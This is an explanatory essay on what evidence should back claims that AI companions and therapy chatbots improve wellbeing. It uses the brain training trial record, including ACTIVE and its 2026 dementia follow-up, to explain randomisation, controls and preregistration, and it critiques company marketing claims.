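# What evidence should back claims that AI companions improve users' wellbeing

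## AI companions, the claims made for them and how a benefit is tested

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support rather than for tasks. A therapy chatbot is one offered to relieve depression, anxiety or another mental health problem. Replika, on sale since 2017, and Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, are companions. Wysa, Youper and Ash are therapy chatbots or similar products. Companies sell both with benefit claims, which are express or implied statements that using the product makes the user better off.

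The Harvard psychologist Julian De Freitas (2026) distinguishes companions from ordinary assistants in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He writes that companions give empathetic rather than neutral replies, have no specific task to finish, and exist to sustain a long-term bond. This describes the products well enough, but most people who confide in a chatbot use one that wasn't built for that purpose.

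### How many people use them

User figures for AI companion platforms are large and hard to compare. De Freitas gives more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai and 2.5 million for Replika. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* gives a lower figure for Character.AI, 20 million users a month.

Surveys are a better guide, though their headline figures differ. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of US adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share of "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users. Most of the gap comes from Elon's definition, which included anyone who had used a language model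 in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was amusement, which 66% of the group chose. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, or about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. And 32% had discussed their feelings with one, or about 9% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for emotional support. Together, the surveys suggest that about one in ten American adults uses a chatbot for emotional support and about one in twenty uses one for company.

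Young people use AI companions more than older people do. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) states its main result in its title, and De Freitas cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. The University of Sussex's *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* reports that more than one in three British residents use AI to support their mental health. That is much higher than Pew's figure, but differences in wording may explain much of the gap.

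General assistants account for most of this use. Among the companion users Elon surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 64% had used Google's Gemini, while 8% had used Character.AI. Someone who uses ChatGPT to check facts can easily ask it for advice about a quarrel too. In the same group, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name. Newsday describes people who talk to such apps much as they would to a close friend or a therapist.

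Users may still form different bonds with different products. De Freitas reports that Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. A result from one product therefore may not apply to the other. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Got emotional wellness app?*, De Freitas pointed out that people now use AI for purposes well beyond what its makers advertise. A maker can therefore make no claim of benefit even if millions of people use its product for comfort.

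### Six kinds of claim

Where companies do make claims, their wording varies a great deal in how much it commits them to.

The mildest claims describe what using the app is like. In the App Store text for Replika (version 12.1.1), its maker Luka calls the companion "available 24/7 for whatever's on your mind". Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, quotes another Replika slogan, "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side". Anyone can check the availability claim by opening the app at different times of day. "On your side" is vaguer, and a lonely reader could reasonably take it as an offer of comfort.

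Some makers go further and claim an immediate effect on how users feel. Slingshot AI writes that Ash (version 2.8.5) "can help right now" with stress, anxiety or a bad day. The makers of Flourish, a wellness app, address "anyone who wants to feel a little better". These claims cover the next half hour, so a researcher can test them in about that time.

It takes much longer to test a claim about lasting wellbeing or loneliness. Slingshot AI also tells App Store readers that people who talk to Ash a few times a week or more have, on average, "about one more meaningful real-world relationship". Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, a talking robot for older people, made a stronger claim in April 2024. Its post *The benefits of an AI-driven social robot for area agencies on aging* (2024) says New York State found that ElliQ "reduced loneliness by 95%". This could mean that loneliness scores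 fell by 95%, which would be astonishing, or that 95% of users reported some improvement, however small. The post gives no scale, time period or comparison group. It also reports, more clearly, that 80% of respondents felt less lonely "when the robot was with them". The company lists this under "proven outcomes", but it is a claim about immediate feeling.

Some marketing compares the product with a person or with therapy. An older App Store description of Luka's *Replika* called it an AI "so good it almost seems human". The makers of Flourish quote a customer who said, "It's like therapy, but on my own terms". Taken literally, such claims need a trial that compares the product with people or therapists.

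Other claims are about treating a condition. Wysa uses the words "Clinically-proven to reduce employee depression" on an undated page for employers, and "Proven to reduce depression and anxiety symptoms" on a page aimed at Britain's National Health Service. The employers' page also carries a disclaimer that Wysa "cannot and will not offer medical or clinical advice". Slingshot AI likewise writes that Ash is no replacement for medical treatment. De Freitas said in the Gazette interview that many wellness apps are in a "gray zone", because their makers avoid the rules for clinical products by not naming an illness, yet attract people who are ill with phrases such as "may help reduce stress".

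The last kind of claim appeals to science itself, and companies can add it to any of the others. Under the heading "PROVEN EFFECTIVE BY SCIENTISTS", the makers of Youper say that it draws on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a well-studied talking treatment that teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They also cite a Stanford study in which symptoms improved "after using the Youper app". Evidence for CBT doesn't show that an app drawing on it works, and improvement after use is weaker evidence than it sounds, for reasons explained next. In May 2026 Flourish Science, the company behind Flourish, cited stronger evidence, "large-scale randomized controlled trials".

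### Why before-and-after scores mislead

Wysa bases its claim to employers on a drop in frequent users' average score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The average fell from 18.92 to 13.07, or 31%. Even if these figures are accurate, Wysa may not have caused any of the drop.

A woman whose PHQ-9 score drifts between 8 and 16 over a year is most likely to look for help in a week when it is 16. Six weeks later it will probably be nearer 12, her usual score, whether or not she uses an app. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it appears whenever people enter a study because of an extreme score. Some people also recover for reasons unrelated to the app, since many episodes of depression lift by themselves and people who seek help from an app often also seek it from a doctor or relative. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these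 changes from the app's effect.

Slingshot AI's own study of Ash also lacked a comparison group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited American adults through advertisements and kept those who scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or on a similar anxiety questionnaire. The 299 participants began with an average PHQ-9 score of 15.45 and were clearly better at ten weeks. Hull and colleagues concede that the improvement may reflect spontaneous remission or placebo effects, but reply that it exceeds what other researchers have seen in untreated or placebo groups. That is some evidence for a benefit, but those groups consisted of different people recruited in other ways, so nobody knows how far this sample would have recovered without Ash.

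The remedy is random assignment, in which researchers recruit people who all want help and randomly choose which of them get the chatbot. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar in severity, motivation, how many were having an unusually bad week, and things nobody thought to measure. Both groups will then drift back towards their usual level and recover naturally at about the same rate. The difference between them at the end is therefore the effect of being offered the chatbot instead of whatever the other group got, plus or minus some chance variation that shrinks as the groups grow.

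Comparing heavy users with light users does not show whether an app improves wellbeing, because people choose how much they use it. Wysa also advertises a 40% improvement among regular users compared with infrequent ones, but someone who is recovering may have more energy to keep up a daily habit, and someone who feels no better may delete the app.

### Effect size and the other terms of a trial

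Researchers usually express a difference between groups as an effect size, d: the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Say that after eight weeks the chatbot group averages 10 on the PHQ-9, the comparison group averages 12, and the standard deviation is 5. Then

d = (12 − 10) / 5 = 0.4

and, if scores follow the usual bell curve, the average chatbot user is doing better than about 66% of the comparison group.

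Researchers also use d for before-and-after changes, where it means something different. Hull and colleagues report a d of 0.93 for depression at ten weeks. Given the spread of scores at the start (4.95), that is a fall of roughly 4.6 points. If similar people without Ash had improved by 3 points over the same weeks (an invented figure, since the study cannot supply a real one), the part due to Ash would be 1.6 points, and d would be about 0.32. The 0.93 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.4 from a randomised trial. An average can also hide differences between people. In the same study, 57% of participants followed a path that the researchers class as non-responding.

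Blinding means keeping participants unaware of which group they are in, so that their expectations do not affect the result. A drug trial can use a dummy pill, but participants in a chatbot trial know whether they are talking to a chatbot. They also usually rate their own mood, which makes it unusually hard to remove the expectation effect, the change that comes from believing a product will help.

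Intention to treat means analysing everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the product. This keeps the fair comparison that randomisation created and shows buyers what happens to people who get the app. Slingshot AI, by contrast, reports on the App Store that 91% "made progress or met goals", counting only people who talk to Ash a few times a week or more. In the company's study, participants averaged about three sessions a week during the first six weeks, then fewer than one every two weeks until the sixth month.

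Dropout matters because the people who leave may differ from those who stay. Hull and colleagues had six-week symptom scores for 217 of their 299 participants. They checked for an effect of the missing scores and found no significant difference, which is partly reassuring. But they included only people who had completed at least one follow-up, so the 299 left out anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and quit before then.

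Preregistration means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before the results are in, so that researchers cannot measure ten things and report only the one that improved. For example, *Real-world investigation of the use of a mental health chatbot app*, in the ISRCTN registry, records the prediction that patients waiting for mental health services would be more likely to see their depression and anxiety ease with Wysa than without it. Companies can also preregister tests of their own products. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered six-week randomised trial of Flourish with 486 undergraduates, and Zhao is chief executive of the company that makes Flourish.

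### Why brain training is the comparison

AI companions resemble an earlier consumer product, brain training. Companies sold games and exercises, without a doctor's involvement, as ways to improve memory, attention or other mental abilities. The mechanism was plausible, since practice does improve skills, and users got better on convenient measures, above all the games themselves. But the companies also made claims about everyday life, which depend on transfer, meaning improvement on something other than what the user practised. How far the training transferred was long disputed. With AI companions, the mechanism is plausible because people like to feel heard, and the convenient measure is mood after a chat. 77% of Elon's companion users say they often or sometimes feel better after talking to AI. The claims are again about the rest of life, in this case loneliness and friendships.

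The comparison with brain training fails in one respect, because self-report has more authority on wellbeing than on memory. Someone who feels sharper but recalls no more words from a list than before is mistaken about her memory. But if a user reports that she is less lonely, no test can simply prove her wrong, because wellbeing is partly what she says it is. It can still be unclear which of her reports to believe. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,365 French adults in which those who chatted with a bot for four weeks enjoyed the conversations but also reported more loneliness than the comparison group.

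## What brain training trials found and why scientists disagreed

Nintendo brought brain training to a mass market in 2005 with *Brain Age*, a set of short puzzles for its handheld console. The game and its sequel sold 34 million copies over about ten years. Lumos Labs followed with Lumosity, a collection of online games that had more than 70 million members by 2016. Posit Science sold its BrainHQ exercises partly through insurers and organisations for older people, and Cogmed sold memory training through schools and clinics.

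The argument for the different products was much the same. *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016), a long review of the evidence, sets it out at the start. The reasoning is that people who score well on tests of memory, attention and reasoning tend to do better at school and at work, and practice raises the scores, so practice should help people do better in both places.

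### Where the argument breaks

Both premises are sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A test score is only a sign of an ability, and practice can raise the score without improving the ability. Simons and colleagues illustrate this with the Useful Field of View test, which measures how quickly people take in objects at the centre and edge of a screen. Older drivers who do badly on it have more crashes, but giving a driver the answers in advance would raise her score and leave her driving unchanged. Practice is less extreme than that, but it can also teach people the quirks of one task. The link between scores and crashes may also come from something that affects both and that the training doesn't change, such as general health.

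A companion maker would make the same mistake if it argued that chatting brings users friends because a chat cheers them up and cheerful people have more friends.

The argument requires transfer. Psychologists call it near transfer when people improve on a task much like the one they practised, and far transfer when the new task has little in common with it. If a girl practises recalling digits in reverse order by clicking on a screen, and then gets better at saying them aloud in reverse order, that is near transfer at most. An improvement in her school marks, which is what her parents are paying for, would be far transfer.

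Psychologists had reasons to doubt far transfer long before computers. Early in the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike found that students who practised estimating the areas of rectangles got better at estimating rectangles but not other shapes. Chess grandmasters can recall a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, but they recall randomly placed pieces only slightly better than amateurs do. "Near" and "far" are matters of degree, and Simons and colleagues admit that nobody has a full theory of what makes two tasks similar. Two scientists can therefore look at the same result and disagree about how far the benefit transferred.

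### The trials that shaped the dispute

In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues seemed to have found far transfer. They used a memory exercise called the dual n-back, in which a person follows a stream of letters and a stream of squares at once and presses a key whenever an item matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The exercise gets harder as the person improves. Thirty-four people practised for 8, 11, 17 or 19 sessions of about 25 minutes, and 35 others did no training. Before and after, everyone took a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The trained people gained more, and those who practised longest gained most. Simons and colleagues took the result to imply a rise of about 6 IQ points from just under six hours of practice. An intensive programme that worked with children from infancy to the age of five had produced a similar gain.

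The study had serious weaknesses. The four training groups averaged fewer than nine people each and took different tests with different time limits, so the apparent advantage of longer practice is unreliable. The comparison group did nothing between the two tests, so its members had no particular reason to expect a better score the second time.

Thomas Redick and colleagues tried again in 2013 with better safeguards. Their participants did 20 sessions of the same kind of exercise and took 17 tests of mental ability, including eight of fluid intelligence. One comparison group did nothing, and another practised searching for items on a screen, which makes little demand on working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it). People who did the training thought they had become more intelligent, but their scores showed no significant transfer. They would presumably have written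 good testimonials, so testimonials can mislead. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* describes another attempt, in which young adults kept their gains on the exercise itself for at least six months but did no better than untrained people on anything else.

A larger trial, published by Adrian Owen and colleagues in 2010, had broadly similar results. It ran online for six weeks with 11,430 participants, recruited with the help of the BBC. Those who trained improved at every task they practised but not at other tasks, even closely related ones. The sessions were short, so a defender of brain training could argue that participants had not trained enough.

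Lumos Labs got a better result from its own trial, published by Joseph Hardy and colleagues in 2015. The trial randomly assigned 9,919 people to Lumosity games or crossword puzzles for at least 15 minutes a day, five days a week, over ten weeks. The Lumosity group improved more on a set of seven mental tests (d = 0.26) and on questions about their own thinking and wellbeing (d = 0.25). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 puts the average Lumosity player ahead of about 60% of the crossword group. This modest gain would be worth having if it were real and carried over to daily life.

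There are good reasons to doubt both. The participants already had free Lumosity accounts, so most had probably seen the company's advertising, and their reward for finishing was a six-month subscription. Those given crosswords could easily guess that they were in the control group. More of the crossword group dropped out (53% against 47%), and the researchers analysed only 4,715 people, fewer than half of those they had randomised. Several of the tests also resembled the games, including one that, like one of the games, involved fast arithmetic. Simons and colleagues also point out that Lumos Labs paid for the trial and employed five of its seven authors. The crosswords made this a fairer test than Jaeggi's, but expectation and near transfer could still explain the whole difference.

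The broadest check on far transfer came from Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme, who in 2016 pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working-memory training. People got better at tasks similar to the ones they had practised. The researchers also looked at five more distant abilities, including reading comprehension and arithmetic. Compared with active control groups, which spend a similar time on some other activity, trained people improved significantly more on only one of the five. That advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures.

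Jacky Au and colleagues, who had pooled 20 studies and found a gain of 3 to 4 IQ points, questioned whether weak control groups explained the positive results. They pointed out that studies with active controls also differed from the others in other ways, such as how much participants were paid. This objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the training works.

### Two letters about one literature

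In October 2014, Stanford's Center on Longevity and Germany's Max Planck Institute for Human Development published an open letter signed by more than 70 psychologists and neuroscientists. The signatories objected to the claim that brain games give consumers a scientifically grounded way to slow or reverse mental decline, and wrote that there was "no compelling scientific evidence to date that they do". That December, 133 scientists and therapists replied with their own letter on the website Cognitive Training Data. They cited "dozens of randomized controlled trials" and wrote that many studies had found lasting gains that carried over to everyday life.

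The two groups agreed that companies often exaggerated. They disagreed partly because they answered different questions. The first letter was about whether a consumer had good reason to buy a brain game against mental decline. The second was about whether "certain cognitive-training regimens" did any good beyond the practised task, which takes much less evidence to establish. Simons and colleagues suspected that the groups also applied different standards to the same studies. Commercial interest may also have played a part, since the second letter's signatories included founders of several brain training companies, and Michael Merzenich, a co-founder of Posit Science, owned the website's address.

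The second letter came with a published list of 132 papers in support, so Simons and colleagues could check the literature that the industry's defenders had themselves chosen.

Of the 132 papers, 21 were reviews with no new data and five measured only the task that people had practised. Fourteen had no comparison group, and six had one but hadn't assigned people to it at random. Fifteen came from a single large trial, ACTIVE, which is discussed separately below. The remaining 71 covered other randomised trials. In 22 of these the control group carried on as usual, and in 49 it did some other activity.

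Even 71 overstates the evidence, because researchers had often spread one trial over several papers. One trial of people with schizophrenia accounted for 11 papers on the list and another for seven. Many researchers had also measured a dozen or more outcomes without correcting for chance findings. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless product tested on 20 outcomes will appear to work on one of them, on average. The active control groups often watched educational DVDs or did crosswords, and no one had checked whether they expected to improve as much as the people doing the training.

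IMPACT, one of the stronger trials on the list, is an example of a good result. Nearly 500 older adults spent 40 hours on either Posit Science's listening exercises or educational DVDs with quizzes. The exercise group improved more on tests of memory and attention, most of which the tester read aloud. Three months later, the group's advantage on the main measure had disappeared, though some other advantages remained. Simons and colleagues call the improvement narrow transfer because listening practice had raised scores on listening tests.

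A claim about driving was also weak because it depended on which participants the researchers counted. They combined two trials and reported that 9% of older people with speed training gave up driving over the next three years, against 14% of the control group. This analysis included only people who attended at least eight of ten sessions. When the researchers analysed everyone as randomised (intention to treat), the difference was no longer significant. The reported result was also not clearly good, because the training may have made people more confident without making them safer.

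Of 24 companies that sold brain training, half cited no peer-reviewed evidence on their websites. Scientific Learning Corporation listed 51 items for its reading program Fast ForWord, but only one was a randomised trial. In that trial, children who used Fast ForWord did no better on the main language test than children who played other educational computer games. Cogmed had more and better evidence, which consistently showed improvement on similar memory tasks (near transfer). But in a large preregistered trial of six- and seven-year-olds with poor working memory, the trained children were no better at reading, spelling or mathematics one or two years later.

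Simons and colleagues concluded that there is extensive evidence that brain training improves performance on the practised tasks, less evidence that it helps with similar tasks, and little evidence that it helps with distantly related tasks or daily life. None of the studies they checked met all of the best practices they identified for such trials.

### What the companies replied

Posit Science's chief executive, Henry Mahncke, answered the Stanford letter in a post that the company's site now dates to 2023. Posit Science (2023) agrees that companies should not exaggerate and that buyers should expect randomised trials. But Mahncke wrote that his company had done what the critics asked, with more than 70 peer-reviewed papers, most of them by independent academics. He complained that the signatories had mentioned only one study and had not published a systematic review. That was a reasonable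 criticism in 2014, and Simons and colleagues set out to provide such a review in 2016.

The company objected to their review too. A Posit Science employee who had worked on IMPACT accused the reviewers of factual errors in a post on BrainHQ, the company's product site. One accusation was that they had missed that IMPACT named its primary outcome in advance. The published review discusses IMPACT's primary outcome measures, so this complaint has little force against it.

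Two other objections are stronger. The first is that the reviewers had set a standard "that no study can meet", because they wanted a control activity that participants could not tell from the training but that had no benefit of its own. Brain training has no equivalent of a dummy pill, but researchers can still choose a control activity that looks equally promising and ask both groups how much they expect to improve.

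The other objection is that the reviewers criticised studies one by one and ignored what they showed together. The company's best example is speed training. In four separate randomised trials, people who received it became faster at everyday tasks such as looking up a phone number. Simons and colleagues had singled this out as a possible exception worth further study. Repetition makes a lucky result less likely, but it doesn't remove a bias that the trials share. If the trained group expects to improve more in all four trials, the same false gain can appear in each.

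Cogmed's founder, the neuroscientist Torkel Klingberg, objects to judging all brain training together and, in Cogmed's *Can 22 Hours of Cognitive Training Cut Your Dementia Risk*, calls dismissing the entire field questionable logic. He is right that one product's failure doesn't refute claims about another, and for the same reason one product's success can't support them.

### The ACTIVE trial over ten years

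ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) is the largest trial in this field with a long follow-up. In 1998 and 1999, researchers in six areas of the US recruited 2,802 people aged 65 or over who had no serious mental impairment, and randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups had up to ten training sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. One learned memory strategies, another learned to find patterns in a series, and the third did speed training. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed training. A person identifies an object that flashes up in the centre of a screen while also spotting a second one near the edge, and the flashes get shorter as she improves. The fourth group had no training and no contact with the trainers.

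The results over the first ten years closely fit the general pattern. The table shows each training group's advantage over the control group, in standard deviations, using figures that Simons and colleagues collected.

| Training | Trained ability, straight after | Trained ability, year 10 | Own report of daily tasks, year 10 | Tested everyday problem-solving, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
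| Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Speed | 1.46 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Speed training had a very large effect on tests of the same skill, and the effect was still over half a standard deviation after ten years. But it didn't improve memory, reasoning, or even reaction times on other tasks.

The last two columns are the most relevant to AI companions. After ten years, all three training groups reported less trouble with daily tasks than the control group did, but they did no better when testers gave them everyday problems to solve. The memory group reported the biggest benefit even though its memory advantage had almost disappeared, so the memory exercises themselves seem unlikely to have caused it. The sessions also offered company and encouragement, and Simons and colleagues suspect that these, or the participants' expectations, explain the reports. Nobody can tell which, because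 the control group got nothing.

### Dementia after twenty years

Coe, Miller and colleagues published the trial's most striking result in February 2026, in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*. They linked participants to bills sent to Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, and looked for dementia diagnoses up to the end of 2019. This was much better than asking people how they felt, because the records came from doctors outside the trial and covered people who had long since stopped attending its tests.

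Coe and colleagues could analyse 2,021 of the original 2,802 people. Most of the others (725) had a private form of Medicare whose records are incomplete. Another 39 could not be matched to the records, nine already had a diagnosis and eight had died in the year they joined.

The researchers report hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which diagnoses occur in two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that, among people still alive and undiagnosed at any given time, the trained group receives diagnoses at three quarters of the control group's rate. The range in brackets is the 95% confidence interval, roughly the values that fit the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference. All the ratios below account for participants' age, health and other characteristics at the start of the trial.

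| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 239 of 491 (49%) | |
| Memory, everyone | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, everyone | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, everyone | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Memory with boosters | 123 of 271 (45%) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) |
| Memory without boosters | 79 of 185 (43%) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
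| Reasoning with boosters | 119 of 264 (45%) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) |
| Reasoning without boosters | 76 of 185 (41%) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
| Speed with boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
| Speed without boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

No training group as a whole differed significantly from the control group. The three ratios are also nearly identical, so these rows provide no evidence that speed training differed in effect from the other types.

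The significant result appears only after the groups are split by booster sessions, which were up to four extra sessions 11 months after the start and up to four more at 35 months. Only people who had completed at least eight of the ten original sessions could be randomly chosen for boosters. That rule is sensible for sessions meant to maintain earlier gains, but it makes the comparison with the control group unfair. People who fell ill or lost interest in the first weeks could not enter the booster groups, while similar people stayed in the control group.

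Among the 160 trained people who missed too many sessions to qualify for boosters, 52% later received a diagnosis of dementia, against 43% of those who qualified. Some of the gap between 40% and 49% could therefore come from who was left in each group. But selection is unlikely to explain all of it, because the speed trainees without boosters had also completed at least eight sessions, and they did no better than the control group.

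A fairer comparison uses only the 465 speed trainees who qualified for boosters, because chance decided which of them got the extra sessions. The hazard ratio was 0.81, which suggests a benefit, but the interval, 0.66 to 1.0, just reached the point of no difference. This comparison also tests only whether boosters help people who have already trained. Taken at face value, the two speed results imply that the first ten sessions did nothing for dementia and up to eight more produced the entire benefit. Coe and colleagues suggest that people may need a larger dose, or that the boosters worked because the exercise kept adapting as people improved. The pattern could also be due to chance.

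The likelihood that the result is due to chance depends on how many comparisons the researchers made and which they had planned. They preregistered the study, but the registration left out the boosters. Coe and colleagues call this inadvertent and note that boosters were part of the trial's design from the beginning, which earlier publications confirm. So they didn't invent the subgroups after seeing the data. But we can't tell from the registration whether they had always meant to treat boosted speed training as a main test. It was the only one of six booster comparisons with the control group that was significant.

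In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, the UCL statistician Baptiste Leurent makes much the same criticism. He regards the three whole-group comparisons as the only valid randomised ones and faults the researchers for not adjusting for multiple tests. Six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, have about a 26% chance of producing at least one. The six here share a control group, so that figure is only a rough guide. The confidence interval for boosted speed training implies a p value of about 0.02, but the simplest correction for six tests would require a p value below about 0.008.

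Earlier work gives some support to the 2026 finding on boosted speed training. *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) reports that ACTIVE researchers had already found 29% less dementia in the speed group after ten years, with a further reduction for each booster session. But both findings come from the same participants in the same trial, so the second does not replicate the first.

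The control group's lack of contact is also a problem, though a smaller one than for self-reports. Believing in an exercise probably won't prevent a dementia diagnosis two decades later, but meeting other people regularly or taking a new interest in one's health might conceivably make some difference.

### How the result was sold

On the day the study came out, Posit Science (2026) announced "a world's first" and told readers that the speed exercise was available exclusively in BrainHQ. The company explained that the 25% reduction was in the booster group, but not that the speed group as a whole showed no significant benefit. It also presented "that the benefit was unique to speed training" as a key result, which the study cannot establish. Coe and colleagues compared each kind of training only with the control group, and the intervals for boosted speed, memory and reasoning training overlap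 heavily.

Nine days later, Posit Science left out the boosters and credited the 25% to "a modest amount of speed-of-processing brain training", less than 23 hours over three years. It offered a $96-a-year subscription that includes the speed exercise and 28 others that ACTIVE never tested. Karlene Ball, a study author who helped develop the exercise, owns stock in the company, as the paper discloses.

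Cogmed went further, since it doesn't sell the speed exercise. Klingberg accurately reported the need for boosters, then called 22 hours of "focused mental effort" a remarkably good deal for cutting the risk of dementia by a quarter. He draws a wider lesson from the speed exercise because it trained attention and adapted to the user, and he thinks these may be the features that matter. That is a hypothesis about why the exercise might have worked. Showing that Cogmed's program has the same effect would take a trial of that program.

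Public bodies were not always more careful. NIH, the American health research agency that funded the study, stated that only people who had speed training with booster sessions had benefited. But in the same release its director, Jay Bhattacharya, credited "simple brain training, done for just weeks". People who did the weeks of speed training without boosters had a hazard ratio of 1.01, which means no apparent benefit.

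Two outside experts told AARP, the American organisation for older people, that the study was a reason to stay mentally active, not an endorsement of any product. One suggested learning an instrument or playing pickleball. That may be good advice, but ACTIVE didn't test either activity.

The study supports a much narrower claim. In people with an average age of about 74 and no serious mental impairment, one exercise, speed training, may lower the rate of dementia diagnoses when it is taught in supervised sessions and repeated after one and three years. The size of the benefit is uncertain, since the confidence interval runs from a 41% reduction to a 5% reduction even before correction for multiple tests. A new trial that specifies speed training with booster sessions as its main test in advance, and gives the control group an equally sociable activity, could confirm or refute this claim.

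Even if this result were confirmed, it would not show that brain training works in general. The memory and reasoning courses were also brain training, and neither had a significant effect on dementia. Nor would the result show whether Cogmed improves school marks or Lumosity improves job performance. AI companions differ from one another at least as much as these exercises do, so a good trial of one companion would provide equally little evidence about the others.

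## The case for requiring a trial of the product before any claim

Some researchers conclude from the brain training record that a company should not claim its product helps people until a sound trial has shown that it does. If a company claims scientific proof, Simons and colleagues write, "it must adhere to best scientific practices". They add that a promising early result "should not be translated to the marketplace" until researchers have tested it more rigorously. Their model is medicine, where a company may explore a new drug with small, loose studies but may not use them to promote it. All drugs that enter the last and strictest stage of testing looked promising earlier, but only 25% to 30% of them show enough benefit to go on sale.

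Simons and colleagues addressed claims of scientific proof, but the strictest version of the rule covers any claim of benefit, because someone who reads that an app reduces loneliness will assume that somebody checked. It restricts only what companies say, so a maker could still sell an untested companion as fun to talk to.

### Why buyers can't check for themselves

A user can't tell from experience alone whether six months with an AI companion made her less lonely, because she would need to know how she would have felt without it. If she signed up just after a bereavement, some of the loneliness would probably have eased anyway.

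Buyers also tend to believe this kind of claim. In a 2014 AARP survey of 1,200 adults, 52% had heard of brain training, and more than half of those agreed that it improved memory, prevented memory loss and raised IQ. These beliefs went well beyond the evidence. Simons and colleagues worry most about buyers who are ill or impaired, because a useless product can take up time they might have spent on an effective treatment.

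Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for a trial, because people who like a product are more likely to keep using it and to answer surveys about it. NewDays, a Seattle startup, sells an AI companion called Sunny to people with memory problems. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Former Amazon, Google X execs launch NewDays, an AI-powered treatment program*, more than 1,000 users signed up during the pilot, and 100% of survey respondents felt "better" or "a lot better" after using the full program, which includes visits with clinicians. The company's figures don't include the number of respondents. Few treatments help everyone, so a 100% result suggests that the disappointed users had already left.

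Companies also have an incentive to run weak studies, which are cheap, quick and more likely to give a positive result. Advertisements can quote them as easily as strong ones. A company that pays for a strict trial risks finding no benefit, while its rival can advertise a before-and-after score next month. Simons and colleagues cite a review of software that helps doctors make decisions, in which 74% of studies run by the developer found an improvement, compared with 28% of those run by independent researchers. Some of that gap may arise because developers are better at setting up their own software, but most buyers won't have the developer's help.

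### What each safeguard prevents

Simons and colleagues set out the practices a sound trial should follow, each of which prevents a particular mistake. A company could use them to test a claim that its companion makes retired people less lonely.

The researchers should measure loneliness before anyone gets the companion. Otherwise, a group that is less lonely at the end may have been less lonely at the start. They should also compare the two groups' improvements directly. If the companion group improves by 3 points and the other group by 2.5, the first change may be statistically significant and the second not, even though the companion has made almost no difference.

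Random assignment prevents researchers from crediting the product with differences that already existed between people who choose to use it and people who don't. Experienced video-game players, for example, sometimes have a broader span of attention than novices, but that may be why they took up games. Retired people who choose an AI companion may likewise be those already trying to rebuild their social lives.

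Randomisation works well only with large groups. With ten people in each group, the birth of one participant's grandchild can shift a group's average wellbeing. Simons and colleagues estimate that a trial with one reliable measure needs more than 100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect. With a less reliable measure it needs 200, and with five such measures nearly 300. Smaller trials often miss real benefits, and journals are more likely to publish the ones that find a benefit by chance than the ones that find none.

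A matched active control group stops the company from crediting the chatbot with the effects of other parts of the trial, such as calls from research staff or a new daily routine. Simons and colleagues point out that even a useless activity can count as an active control. The control activity should therefore share everything with the product except the ingredient that supposedly works, and people should expect equally good results from both. Asking participants what they expect can influence their expectations, so researchers can ask a separate group instead. If people expect less from the companion than from the control activity and its users still improve more, expectation can't explain the result.

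Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing the most favorable analysis after they have seen the data. Among large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, 57% of those published before 2000 reported a benefit, compared with 8% after registration became compulsory that year. Registration probably explains some of the fall, but perhaps not all of it, because medicine changed in other ways over the same decades.

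When researchers spread one trial over several papers and leave out the outcomes that didn't improve, a few chance results can look like repeated successes. Full reporting prevents this.

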